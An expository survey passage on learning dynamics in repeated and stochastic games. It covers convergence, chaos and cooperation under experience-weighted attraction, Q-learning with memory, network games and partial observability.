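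A higher temperature can take players further from a Nash equilibrium. *Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) shows that at a quantal response equilibrium with temperature $\tau$, no player with $m$ actions can gain more than $\tau \ln m$ by switching. In rock-paper-scissors $L$ is 2, since Rock earns 1 against Scissors and −1 against Paper, so the crude condition requires a temperature above 2. At a temperature of 2 the bound on possible gains is already about 2.2, which is uninformative because no player can gain more than 2 in this game.

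The same paper covers games that differ slightly from a zero-sum game with two or more players. If the most that any player can gain from any switch differs by less than $d$ between the two games, the strategies of $n$ players end up within a KL distance of $nd/\tau$ of the zero-sum game's equilibrium, even if they never settle. Chaos in a nearly zero-sum game can therefore be confined to a small region. At low temperatures, the region may be too large for the bound to be useful.

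Convergence doesn't always benefit the players. The 2023 study of asymptotic convergence also gives a condition under which players who keep changing strategies earn more in total than they would at equilibrium, and its simulations include games in which more exploration makes play converge but lowers payoffs. Players in Shapley's game also earn more while they cycle than at equilibrium.

### Experience-weighted attraction

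Forgetting is one of four settings in experience-weighted attraction (EWA), which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced in 1999 to describe how people learn in laboratory games. At the time, economists had two kinds of model. In belief learning, such as fictitious play, a player predicts the opponent's moves and responds to that prediction. In reinforcement learning, a player repeats moves that have earned high payoffs. Camerer and Ho showed that both are special cases of a single rule.

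The rule has two variables. Experience $E_t$ measures how much past play the player has behind it, and each attraction combines the old attraction with the new payoff, divided by experience:

$$E_t = (1-\alpha)(1-\kappa)E_{t-1} + 1, \qquad Q_t(a) = \frac{(1-\alpha)E_{t-1}Q_{t-1}(a) + w_t(a)\,u_t(a)}{E_t}.$$

The weight $w_t(a)$ is 1 for the action the player took and $\delta$ for the others, so $\delta$ measures how much the player uses its information about actions it didn't take. For example, if $\delta = 0.5$, ties pay nothing, and Row plays Rock against Paper, then Row credits Rock with −1, Paper with 0, and Scissors with 0.5 instead of the 1 it would have earned.

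The fourth setting, $\kappa$, determines whether attractions are totals or averages. At $\kappa = 1$, experience stays at 1 and attractions are sums of discounted payoffs, as in the rule at the start of this section. At $\kappa = 0$, attractions are weighted averages of past payoffs.

| Learning rule | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 |
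| Smooth fictitious play | 0 | finite | 1 | 0 |
| Best reply to the last move | 1 | infinite | 1 | any |
| Multiplicative weights | 0 | finite | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement from own rewards only | any | any | 0 | any |

Camerer and Ho's fits to experimental data rarely fall at these extremes, so Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, studied the settings in between. They found that a longer memory can make convergence either more or less likely. Matching pennies with full feedback shows how. Near the centre, each round multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by the square root of $(1-\alpha)^2 + \beta^2 k^2$, where $k = \alpha + \kappa - \alpha\kappa$ is the weight of a new payoff once experience has levelled off. The players converge if this factor is below 1, which gives the following limits on $\beta$:

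| Memory loss $\alpha$ | Averages ($\kappa = 0$) | In between ($\kappa = 0.25$) | Totals ($\kappa = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.1 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 4.36 | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 2.65 | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When attractions are averages of past payoffs, players with long memories can respond very sharply to them and still converge, because each new payoff barely changes the average. When attractions are totals, old payoffs add up to strong preferences, so forgetting helps players converge. At $\kappa = 0.25$, the limit on $\beta$ is highest when memory loss $\alpha$ is 0.25. Pangallo and colleagues found that the effect of memory reverses exactly where $\alpha = \kappa$.

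### Classifying two-by-two games

Pangallo and colleagues sort two-by-two games by the players' preferences, much as Biggar and Shames do. Of the 16 patterns without ties, 12 are dominance-solvable, like the prisoner's dilemma, and two are cyclic, like matching pennies. The other two have two pure equilibria each. One is the coordination game, and the other is the anticoordination game, such as chicken, in which the players want to choose different actions.

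An earlier version, *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017), describes the same classes with two numbers. Coordination measures how much each player's preference depends on the other's move, and is negative if one player wants to match while the other wants to differ. Dominance measures how strongly the players prefer one action regardless of the other's move. Matching pennies has coordination −1 and dominance 0, and the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 has coordination 0.06 and dominance 0.56. With some exceptions, a game is dominance-solvable if dominance is larger than the absolute value of coordination. Otherwise it is cyclic if coordination is negative, and has two pure equilibria if coordination is positive.

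When players respond strongly to payoffs and use full feedback, a game's class predicts how learning behaves. In dominance-solvable games, play converges to a point at or near the pure equilibrium, and in games with two pure equilibria it usually converges to one of them. In cyclic games, play can keep moving, usually around a limit cycle but sometimes in low-dimensional chaos. In two-action games, this continued movement requires finite steps. In the small-step limit, their state has only two dimensions, so chaos is impossible, and any forgetting makes a cyclic game converge.

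If players respond weakly, all the classes behave alike and play ends up near an even mix. At intermediate response strengths, a coordination game can lose its worse equilibrium. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. At low temperatures, players who start near B stay there. Above a temperature of about 0.28, the resting point near B disappears and they move to the one that favours A, so forgetting leads them to the outcome both prefer.

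Ignoring the payoffs of actions they did not play can also help both players. Take the prisoner's dilemma above with $\alpha = 0$ and $\kappa = 1$. While both players cooperate, the attraction of cooperating grows by 3 per round and that of defecting by $5\delta$, so mutual cooperation is stable if $\delta$ is below 0.6. In Pangallo and colleagues' example, the threshold is two thirds.

### A typical large game

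With 50 actions per player, there are too many classes of game to list, so Galla and Farmer studied what happens in a typical one in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011, published in a journal in 2013). They used a method from the physics of disordered materials, in which atoms push and pull one another with strengths that vary at random but don't change over time. Physicists can't solve the equations for every atom, but in a large sample the averages are nearly the same whatever the details. Galla and Farmer treat a player's actions like the atoms and the payoffs like the forces between them.

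Each cell of the payoff matrix gets a pair of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and the players face the same matrix throughout. The correlation $\Gamma$ between the two payoffs sets how competitive the game is. At $\Gamma = -1$ the game is zero-sum, at 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at 1 both players always earn the same. The players use full feedback and discounted totals ($\delta = \kappa = 1$) with small steps.

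The next step is to average over all possible draws. What an action earns is a sum of many small terms, one for each of the opponent's actions, so from that action's point of view the opponent looks like random noise. But there is also an echo. If Row plays an action more, Column adjusts, and the adjustment changes what the action earns Row. The echo is proportional to $\Gamma$. As the number of actions goes to infinity, the whole game reduces to one equation for a representative action:

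$$\dot x(t) = x(t)\Big[\Gamma\int G(t,t')\,x(t')\,dt' + \eta(t) - \tau\ln x(t) - \rho(t)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the action's probability divided by the average probability, $\eta$ is the noise, $G$ measures how a past push on the action's payoff affects its probability now, and $\rho$ keeps the average of $x$ at 1. The strength of the noise has to match how unevenly the opponent plays. The opponent's actions obey the same equation, so a solution is valid only if the unevenness it produces matches the noise strength it assumes.

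Galla and Farmer then suppose that play has come to rest and test whether it would stay there. The case $\Gamma = 0$ can be done by hand. At rest the noise is a constant $\sqrt q\,z$ for each action, where $z$ is a standard normal number and $q$ is the average of $x^2$. Then $\ln x = (\sqrt q\,z - \rho)/\tau$, so the logarithm of $x$ has variance $s = q/\tau^2$. Since $x$ averages 1, its square averages $e^s$, and this must equal $q$. The condition for rest is therefore

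$$\tau^2 = \frac{e^s}{s}.$$

Now disturb the opponent's probabilities slightly. The payoffs change by a similar amount, and each action responds by $x/\tau$ times as much, so the average squared disturbance is multiplied by $q/\tau^2 = s$ each time it passes from one player to the other. It dies out if $s$ is below 1. The right-hand side of the condition has its minimum, $e$, at $s = 1$, so a stable resting point exists only if

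$$\tau > \sqrt e \approx 1.65.$$

This temperature applies to payoffs scaled to keep the sums at an ordinary size. For 50 actions and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, it corresponds to about 0.23. No stable resting point exists if players discriminate between their actions so sharply that their log-probabilities would have a standard deviation above 1.

For competitive games, where $\Gamma$ is negative, Galla and Farmer solved the equations numerically. The echo stabilises play here, because an action's payoff falls as a player uses it more. The critical temperature falls as $\Gamma$ goes from 0 to −1 and reaches zero at −1, consistent with the proof for zero-sum games. Their simulations with finite numbers of actions closely matched the predicted boundary.

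### One resting point, many or none

The simulations give a phase diagram, a map of what happens at each combination of temperature and correlation:

| | High temperature (fast forgetting) | Low temperature (long memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs positively correlated | One resting point | Many resting points |
| Payoffs negatively correlated | One resting point | Limit cycles or chaos |

When there is only one fixed point, the players reach it from every start. When there are many, the one they reach depends on their starting strategies, as in a coordination game. Limit cycles are common near the boundaries, especially around $\Gamma = 0$. Some runs look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle at a fixed point.

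The chaos can involve many dimensions. In Galla and Farmer's games with 50 actions, the state of play has 98 dimensions, and an action's probability can fall as low as $10^{-72}$ before the action comes back into use. The highest-dimensional chaos appeared at a correlation of about −0.6 with almost no forgetting, and Galla and Farmer don't know why. The players' total payoff alternates between calm periods and bursts of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets.

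A careful observer could learn the pattern of an opponent who follows a limit cycle and exploit it, but predicting high-dimensional chaos from past moves would take an unreasonable amount of data. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable, meaning that any learning rule would end in chaos of this kind. Their evidence covers only one family of rules, and the conjecture can't hold for every game at these settings, because players who forgot faster would settle.

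### Adding players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the method to $p$ players. At $\Gamma = 0$ the boundary becomes

$$\tau = \sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

which is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three, 3.30 for five and 4.95 for ten. The players also have to be closer to an even mix to stay at rest. With ten players, the standard deviation of their log-probabilities at the boundary is one third, compared with 1 for two players. In zero-sum games, two players converge with any forgetting at all, but three or more can remain chaotic over a range of temperatures above zero. Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

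The theory assumes infinitely many actions, but the simulations could test it only in small games, because a game with ten players and ten actions each has a hundred billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues used 50 actions for two players but only four for five players. In the five-player games, the theory overestimated how far the unstable region extends.

The result also depends on how payoffs scale. Sanders and colleagues choose payoffs so that the gaps between the actions' expected payoffs stay about the same size as players are added. If payoffs instead have a standard deviation of 1 in every cell and each player has ten actions, the boundary is at a temperature of 0.52 for two players, 0.23 for three and 0.03 for five. The gaps then shrink as players are added, because good and bad outcomes average out when several opponents randomise. So more players make convergence harder only if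 the stakes, or the players' sensitivity to them, grow enough to offset this.

### Players with few neighbours

In these random games, each player's choice affects every other player. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) object in *Convergence and Connectivity* that this rarely holds in practice. For example, a robot in a swarm may interact only with others in range. In a network game, each player plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours and adds up the payoffs.

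The proof for two players extends to networks, because each link adds an outward push between two players, while forgetting pulls back on each player separately. If every link carries the same game, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues show that play converges when

$$\tau > \tfrac12\,\sigma\,\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, which has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise. It measures how strongly a disturbance can grow as it spreads. For 101 players in rock-paper-scissors with tie payoffs of 0.5 and −0.3, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the guarantees are as follows:

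| Network | Neighbours | $\lambda$ | Temperature that guarantees convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 each | 2 | 0.2 |
| Star | 100 for the centre, 1 for the rest | 10 | 1 |
| Everyone linked | 100 each | 100 | 10 |

In a ring, the threshold stays the same as more players join. If every link is a zero-sum game, $\sigma$ is zero and any amount of forgetting is enough for convergence on any network. Part of the difference between the ring and the full network again comes from larger total payoffs, since a player with 100 neighbours adds up 100 payoffs. If each player earned the average over its neighbours instead, the full network would need a temperature of only 0.1.

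Leonte and colleagues studied random networks, in which each pair of players is linked with probability $P$. They proved that with probability at least $1-\epsilon$

$$\lambda \le (n-1)P + \sqrt{2(n-1)P(1-P)\ln\tfrac{2n}{\epsilon}} + \tfrac23\ln\tfrac{2n}{\epsilon}.$$

The leading term is the expected number of neighbours. Apart from any effect on that term, the total number of players enters only through a logarithm. If players have ten neighbours on average and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the bound is 29 with 200 players and 32.5 with 2,000. If everyone were linked, $\lambda$ would be 199 with 200 players and 1,999 with 2,000. The temperature that guarantees convergence rises in proportion to these numbers.

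They also simulated the step-by-step rule, in which players see the expected payoff of every action. In the rock-paper-scissors network with a link probability of 5 per cent, play converged with more than 150 players at temperatures below 2. With a link probability of 75 per cent, play could fail to converge with as few as 25 players. The pattern was similar when each link carried a different game, a case the theorem doesn't cover. In networks made up of communities, the less connected communities settled at lower temperatures than the densely connected ones.

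### Sampling noise and real games

Most of these results assume that players learn their expected payoffs against the others' mixed strategies, as if they played many rounds between updates. Real players see one sampled move at a time. In matching pennies with a memory loss and intensity of choice of 0.01 each, the noise from sampled moves makes each player's probability of Heads fluctuate around one half with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. Lowering both settings to 0.0001 leaves the temperature unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to about 0.35 points. Pangallo and colleagues report that in most cases noise only blurs the dynamics in this way. Sanders and colleagues expect noise to make irregular play more common, but note that Galla and Farmer studied learning with and without noise and found no dramatic difference.

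It is harder to judge whether random games resemble the ones people play. Galla and Farmer argue that any given game is a possible draw, so one can estimate its correlation and look it up in the phase diagram. Sanders and colleagues add that the normal distribution imposes the least structure for a given mean, variance and correlation. But a possible draw need not be a typical one. In a random game with 50 actions per player, the chance that a given action beats another against all 50 of the opponent's actions is $2^{-50}$. The chance that a player has any action dominated in this way is about two in a trillion. Games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which dominance settles the outcome, therefore contribute almost nothing to the average, and one can't identify them from the correlation alone.

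Chaos can also arise without random payoffs. In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, Metaxas and Sapsis (2026) studied a large population of drivers who choose between two roads, one of which has rare disasters. The drivers use multiplicative weights and keep a fading memory of how risky that road seemed. Their play can settle, cycle or become chaotic, depending on how fast they learn and how fast they revise their view of the risk, but the average use of the roads still converges to equilibrium. Metaxas and Sapsis also cite work in which discounting old payoffs prevents chaos in congestion games under certain conditions.

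The evidence from people is indirect. Galla and Farmer used EWA parameters that economists had fitted to laboratory data and found a pooled ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of about 0.03, which could put learning in non-zero-sum games in or near the chaotic region. But the fitted parameters vary widely between games, with $\delta$ ranging from 0 to 0.94. Players in those experiments also had only a few actions, and Galla and Farmer warn against applying the result for large games directly to small ones.

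## Players who act on the last round or on a partly seen state

Goll and colleagues' Q-learners couldn't punish each other for defecting, because a player without memory must behave the same way whatever happened in the last round. A player who remembers that round can base its next move on it, and a player in a changing environment can base its move on the state it sees. In both cases, an action affects the situation the players face next as well as the current payoff, which changes how they learn.

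### Remembering the last round

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers one round has a strategy made of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. These outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. A Q-learner keeps eight values $Q(s,a)$, one for each pair of last outcome $s$ and action $a$. After it plays $a$ following outcome $s$, earns $r$ and sees the new outcome $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\max_b Q(s',b)$. A learner that always takes the action with the higher value follows one of $2^4 = 16$ deterministic strategies.

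Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, examined which of the 16 strategies remain stable when both players learn. The players take turns, each learning the best reply to the other's current strategy while the other holds it fixed. A strategy counts as stable if it is the only best reply to itself after all four outcomes, including those that two players using it would never reach. They solved the equations for all 16 strategies and found three that are stable.

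In the table, $T$ is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating against a defector. The last two columns give the discount factors that make each strategy stable, first with the usual payoffs and then with $T$ cut from 5 to 4.

| Strategy | After CC, CD, DC, DD | Stable if | $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ | $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
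| Always defect | D, D, D, D | always | any $\gamma$ | any $\gamma$ |
| Grim trigger | C, D, D, D | $\gamma > \frac{T-R}{T-P}$ | $\gamma > 1/2$ | $\gamma > 1/3$ |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C, D, D, C | $\gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}$ | never | $\gamma > 1/2$ |
| Tit-for-tat | C, D, C, D | only in an exact tie | never | only at exactly 1/3 |

Grim trigger's condition is the one from the first section, because a defector gains $T-R$ once and loses $R-P$ in every later round. Win-stay-lose-shift punishes for only one round. After a one-sided defection both players defect, and then both cooperate again. The defector earns $T$ and then $P$ instead of $R$ twice, so cooperating is better if $\gamma(R-P) > T-R$. With the usual payoffs, the defector earns 5 and 1 instead of 3 and 3. The sum is the same but the larger payoff comes first, so any discounting makes defection better. At $\gamma = 0.8$, steady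 cooperation is worth 15 and a single defection is worth 15.4.

Tit-for-tat fails for a different reason. Against a tit-for-tat player, only one's own last move matters. The other player is about to cooperate after both CC and CD, so the best reply is the same in both cases. But tit-for-tat cooperates after CC and defects after CD, and both moves can be best replies only if the player is exactly indifferent between them. At $\gamma = 0.8$ with the usual payoffs, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, the best reply to that is to always defect, and the best reply to constant defection is the same. Players who start with tit-for-tat and learn in turns therefore end up defecting after three steps.

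In 2022, Janusz Meylahn and Lars Janssen used computer algebra to map these chains of best replies for the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and hawk-dove (which has the structure of chicken). In the stag hunt, the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, and the best reply to defection is to defect. Win-stay-lose-shift is the only strategy that two players can share at equilibrium in all three games, though in each game this depends on the payoffs. Meylahn and Janssen also showed that batch Q-learning follows the chains exactly when the batches are infinitely long.

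Strategies that are stable in theory can break down when learners explore. If two grim-trigger players each make the wrong move 5 per cent of the time, cooperation lasts about 10 rounds before one of them slips. It returns only when both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which takes about 400 rounds. Two win-stay-lose-shift players usually cooperate again two rounds after a slip.

### From defection to cooperation

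Always defecting is also stable, so the starting values determine which strategy the learners reach. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that some starting values lead Q-learners from constant defection to win-stay-lose-shift. Their learners usually take the action with the higher value and take the other with a small probability $\epsilon$. They learn by self-play, with both players choosing moves from the same table of values.

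Take the payoffs with $T=4$, a discount factor of 0.8 and no exploration. Always defecting is worth $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ and always cooperating 15. Suppose the table starts with these values:

| Last outcome | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| DD | 7 | 8 |
| CC | 12 | 13 |

1. Both players defect, and the value of defecting after DD sinks from 8 towards 5. When it drops below 7, they try cooperation.
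2. The round ends in CC, where the table still favours defection, so they go back to DD. They now alternate between CC and DD, and defecting after CC turns out to be worth much less than 13. Over a long alternation it would be worth $(1 + 0.8 \times 3)/(1-0.64) = 9.44$.
3. When that value drops below 12, they cooperate after CC as well. The value of cooperating then climbs towards 15, and they never go back.

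The general conditions are that the starting value of cooperating is between 5 and 9.44 after DD and between 9.44 and 15 after CC, and that the starting value of defecting after DD is below that of cooperating after CC. The starting values for cooperating therefore have to be optimistic, but only within these limits.

Cooperation is easier to reach in this example than it looks, because two players who share a table and never explore always make the same move. CD and DC never occur, so neither player finds out what a one-sided defection earns. In effect, a single decision-maker is choosing between 3 and 1. A harder theorem by Bertrand and colleagues allows exploration, so one-sided defections occur and the players have to learn that they aren't worthwhile. It holds if $\epsilon$ and the learning rate are small enough. Bertrand and colleagues saw the same shift to cooperation in deep Q-learning,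 where a neural network replaces the table. But the theorems cover a learner playing its own copy. Two independent learners with separate tables could try cooperation at different times, and each would then earn 0 for it.

### Memory in zero-sum games

The players in matching pennies have nothing to gain jointly, so memory can't add a cooperative equilibrium. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023), in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, proved that in two-action zero-sum games without a pure equilibrium, players who remember one round still have a single equilibrium, in which they ignore their memory and play the one-shot game's equilibrium mix after every outcome. A player who does this earns the value of the game whatever the opponent does, while any other strategy can be exploited by some opponent.

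The learning process changes all the same. Fujimoto and colleagues extended the replicator equation and gradient ascent to players with memory and proved that, with each probability's step weighted by the probability itself, the two give the same dynamics. In matching pennies the reason for the change can be worked out directly. Let Row show Heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta_i$ after outcome $i$, and Column with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon_i$. If outcome $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all rounds, Row's average payoff is

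$$u = 4\sum_i p_i\,\delta_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

If the shares $p_i$ were fixed, the players would in effect be playing four separate games of matching pennies. Each pair $(\delta_i, \varepsilon_i)$ would circle the equilibrium, and the KL distance from equilibrium, summed over both players and all four outcomes, would stay constant as it does without memory. But the shares depend on what the players do, and the sum changes at the rate

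$$\dot D = 4\sum_k \delta_k\varepsilon_k \sum_i \left(\delta_i\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial \delta_i} - \varepsilon_i\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial \varepsilon_i}\right).$$

Everything on the right comes from the players' influence on how often each outcome occurs. A player who shows Heads more often after one outcome also changes how often both players face the other outcomes, and these effects need not cancel.

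The four strategies soon differ even if the players start without using their memory. Suppose both show Heads 80 per cent of the time after every outcome. Heads–Heads then makes up 64 per cent of rounds and Tails–Tails 4 per cent, so each player's strategy after Heads–Heads changes 16 times as fast as the one after Tails–Tails.

Close to equilibrium, the strategies depart from circular paths slowly. To leading order, their distance from equilibrium grows and shrinks by equal amounts over each circuit, and Fujimoto and colleagues needed third-order terms to match their simulations well. Over longer runs, the strategies moved outwards and approached a heteroclinic cycle, in which play moves from one part of the boundary to the next and stays longer at each one. In two of the runs, the players started with every probability of Heads at 80 per cent, except that one of Row's four probabilities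 was 80.1 per cent in the second run. The runs stayed close until about time 320 and were completely different by time 420. The gap grew mostly when the strategies were near the boundary.

Simulations with more actions or longer memories gave the same results. The outward movement was seen in simulations, while the equilibrium was proved unique for two actions and one remembered round. Fujimoto and colleagues add that heteroclinic cycles in general don't converge even on average, so players with memory can lose the time-average convergence otherwise found in zero-sum games.

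Play can converge if only one player, Row, remembers the last round. Learning can come to rest wherever Column shows Heads half the time and Row's four probabilities of showing Heads average one half. Some of these resting points attract play and others repel it. If Row copies Column's last move 60 per cent of the time, Row shows more Heads whenever Column does. Column then loses by favouring either side and returns to an even mix. If Row copies only 40 per cent of the time, Column gains by favouring one side, so this resting point isn't a Nash equilibrium, and play moves away from it. *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium in Learning* (2023) proves that the resting points split into stable and unstable ones in this way, and that paths run from the unstable points to the stable ones.

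### Games with states

A stochastic game has a finite set of states. In state $s$ the players choose a joint action $a$, player $i$ earns $R^i(s,a)$, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. Each player tries to maximize their total discounted reward. A repeated game in which players remember only the last round is a stochastic game whose state is that round's outcome. Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and Fink proved in 1964 that every such game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, in which each player's mix depends only on the current state.

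Real players often can't see the state clearly. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) give each player an observation $o$ instead of the state $s$. Player $i$ sees $o$ in state $s$ with probability $O^i(s,o)$. The players use Q-learning with Boltzmann choice and treat the observation as if it were the state. As in batch Q-learning, they play so many rounds between updates that each learns its exact average results.

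What an action earns after an observation depends on which state the player is probably in. If state $s$ makes up a share $P(s)$ of all rounds, Bayes's rule gives that probability:

$$B^i(o,s) = \frac{O^i(s,o)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} O^i(s',o)\,P(s')}.$$

Suppose the environment is in state A 80 per cent of the time and in state B otherwise, and a player misreads the state a quarter of the time. The player sees "A" when the state is A in 60 per cent of rounds, and sees "A" when the state is B in 5 per cent. After seeing "A", the probability that the state is A is therefore $0.60/0.65 = 0.92$. The player sees "B" when the state is A in 20 per cent of rounds, and sees "B" when the state is B in 15 per cent, so even after seeing "B" the state is more likely to be A, with probability $0.20/0.35 = 0.57$.

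The players never do this calculation. They average the rewards that follow each observation, and that average already weights the states in the right proportions. The shares $P(s)$ follow from the transition probabilities and the players' current strategies, so what an observation implies about the state can change when any player learns.

The remaining steps average over what the player can't see. In state $s$ the other player, $j$, takes action $b$ with probability $Y^j(s,b) = \sum_{o'} O^j(s,o')X^j(o',b)$, where $X^j$ is its strategy. With two players, the average reward of action $a$ after observation $o$ is

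$$\bar R^i(o,a) = \sum_s B^i(o,s)\sum_b Y^j(s,b)\,R^i(s,a,b).$$

In the same way, let $\bar N^i(o,a)$ be the average value of the best action after the next observation. Each player then updates its strategy by

$$X^i(o,a) \;\leftarrow\; \frac{X^i(o,a)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{\alpha\beta\left[(1-\gamma)\bar R^i(o,a) + \gamma \bar N^i(o,a)\right]}}{\text{the sum of the same expression over all actions}},$$

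where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ the intensity of choice. This is multiplicative weights with forgetting, applied separately after each observation. In a test on a single learner, batches of 128 and 1,024 rounds followed the equations well.

### A harmful cycle with one learner

Seeing less of the state can prevent convergence even with a single player. In one of Barfuss and Mann's tests, an agent earns 1 if it moves between a left and a right state and −1 if it stays. An agent that sees the state perfectly learns to alternate and earns 1 per round.

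An agent without memory whose observations are pure noise does best by choosing at random, which earns 0 on average. With a low intensity of choice, 40 after scaling for the discount factor, an agent learned to do this in about 580 updates. At an intensity of 400, the agent fell into a limit cycle. It chose Left almost every time, got stuck in the left state and earned about −1 per round. It then learned that Left was bad, switched to Right and got stuck in the right state. Its average reward was close to −1, the worst possible.

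The cycle depends partly on the model. The agent earns a single reward of 1 at each switch, which vanishes in an infinitely long batch of −1s. Barfuss and Mann suggest retesting the case with learning that is less completely separated from play. The cycle disappears if the observation is right 51 per cent of the time instead of 50. The high-intensity agent then took at most 250 updates to learn a strategy that earned 0.02 per round, while the low-intensity agent took about 600 to learn one that earned 0.013.

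Memory can substitute for observing the state here. An agent whose observations gave it no information, but which remembered its own last action, learned to alternate within two updates and earned 1 per round.

### Two players who see less

In Barfuss and Mann's social dilemma, two players face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with equal probability in each round. Players who can tell without error which game they are in defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt they usually cooperate, though they can end up defecting.

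An example with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs shows what blurred sight does. Let mutual cooperation in the stag hunt earn 5, defection 1 whatever the other does, and lone cooperation 0. Suppose both players cooperate whatever they see, and each misreads the game with probability $\nu$. A player who sees a prisoner's dilemma is right with probability $1-\nu$. If it defects, it gains 2 when it is right and loses 4 when it is wrong, so it keeps cooperating if

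$$2(1-\nu) < 4\nu, \quad\text{that is, if } \nu > \tfrac13.$$

Above this threshold, ignoring exploration, the players can settle on full cooperation and earn 4 on average. When they see the state perfectly, they earn 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 5 in the stag hunt, or 3 on average.

Barfuss and Mann's simulations show this pattern, using their own payoffs. A little noise made the players worse off, because they sometimes defected in the stag hunt by mistake. Above a critical noise level, full cooperation became stable and gave an average payoff of 5. Mutual defection also remained stable, so some starting points still led to a payoff of 0. Near the critical level, learning took much longer to settle.

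Seeing the state badly helps both players only if both see it badly. In the example, if one player sees perfectly and the other sees only noise, the first defects in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in the stag hunt. The second does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2.5, while defecting would earn it 1. The first earns 5, more than either would get if both saw badly. In the simulations, too, the player who saw the state well exploited the other and earned more than at mutual cooperation.

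Barfuss and Mann's other two-player test is a zero-sum game that resembles penalty kicks. The keeper wins if both players choose the same side, and the kicker wins otherwise. The players swap roles when player 1 chooses left as keeper or right as kicker. When both players saw the roles perfectly, play could be chaotic or follow periodic orbits or limit cycles. It remained unstable when both misread the roles a quarter of the time. When the two roles looked identical to them, their rewards quickly settled at zero.

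The equations for this last case are short enough to solve by hand. Let player 1 choose left with probability $x$ and player 2 with probability $y$. Player 1 leaves the keeper role with probability $x$ and returns to it with probability $1-x$, so it is the keeper in a share $1-x$ of rounds. Averaged over the two roles, left earns player 1 more than right by

$$(1-2x)(2y-1),$$

and it earns player 2 more than right by $(2x-1)^2$. The second expression is never negative, so player 2 moves towards left until player 1 mixes evenly. Once $y$ is above one half, the first expression pushes $x$ back to one half from either side. After that neither player has anything to gain, and only exploration moves $y$, slowly, towards one half. In the simulation $y$ had not reached it after 1,000 updates.

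The stability therefore comes from this game's transitions, under which player 1 changes how often it plays each role whenever it favours one action. Seeing less of the state helps in some environments and harms in others, and Barfuss and Mann say that no general recommendation follows. In a third kind of test, a single agent harvested a renewable resource and could not tell some stock levels apart. Most of these simplified views of the stock made learning about 10 per cent faster but lowered the final reward, while a few raised the reward by about 1 per cent.

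### Two-state matching pennies with and without exploration

Players who see the state can also settle if they explore. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies matching pennies with two states. If the coins match, player 1 wins in state A and player 2 wins in state B. The state switches whenever player 1 shows Heads. Each player sees the state and its own reward but not the other's move.

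The players use actor-critic learning, which separates two tasks. The critic estimates the value of each action in each state, and the actor adjusts the strategy towards actions with higher values. In the simulations the critic's step was 0.01 and the actor's was $10^{-7}$, so the value estimates were nearly correct at all times. Let $z$ be the log-odds of Heads for one player in one state and $D$ the difference in value between Heads and Tails, including later rewards. In the small-step limit,

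$$\dot z = D - \eta z,$$

where $\eta$ is the exploration temperature and one unit of time is ten million rounds.

Without exploration, the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how complicated play becomes:

| Discount factor | Play without exploration |
|---|---|
| 0 | Closed loops, separate in each state |
| 0.5 | More intricate paths that follow the theory closely |
| 0.95 | Chaos: changing the starting probabilities by 0.001 soon leads to a different path |

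When the players care only about the current round, each state is an ordinary game of matching pennies. When they care about the future, player 1's choice in one state depends on the payoff it expects in the other, which couples the two loops. The largest Lyapunov exponent stays close to zero for most discount factors and turns positive at high ones.

Geng and colleagues proved that, without exploration, no stochastic game has an equilibrium that uses every action and attracts all nearby paths. As in the one-state case, a region of starting points can't shrink to a point, but here the conserved quantity is a weighted volume, with weights between $(1-\gamma)^K$ and $(1+\gamma)^K$ for $K$ states. With two states and a discount factor of 0.95, a region could shrink to about 1/1,500 of its original size but no further.

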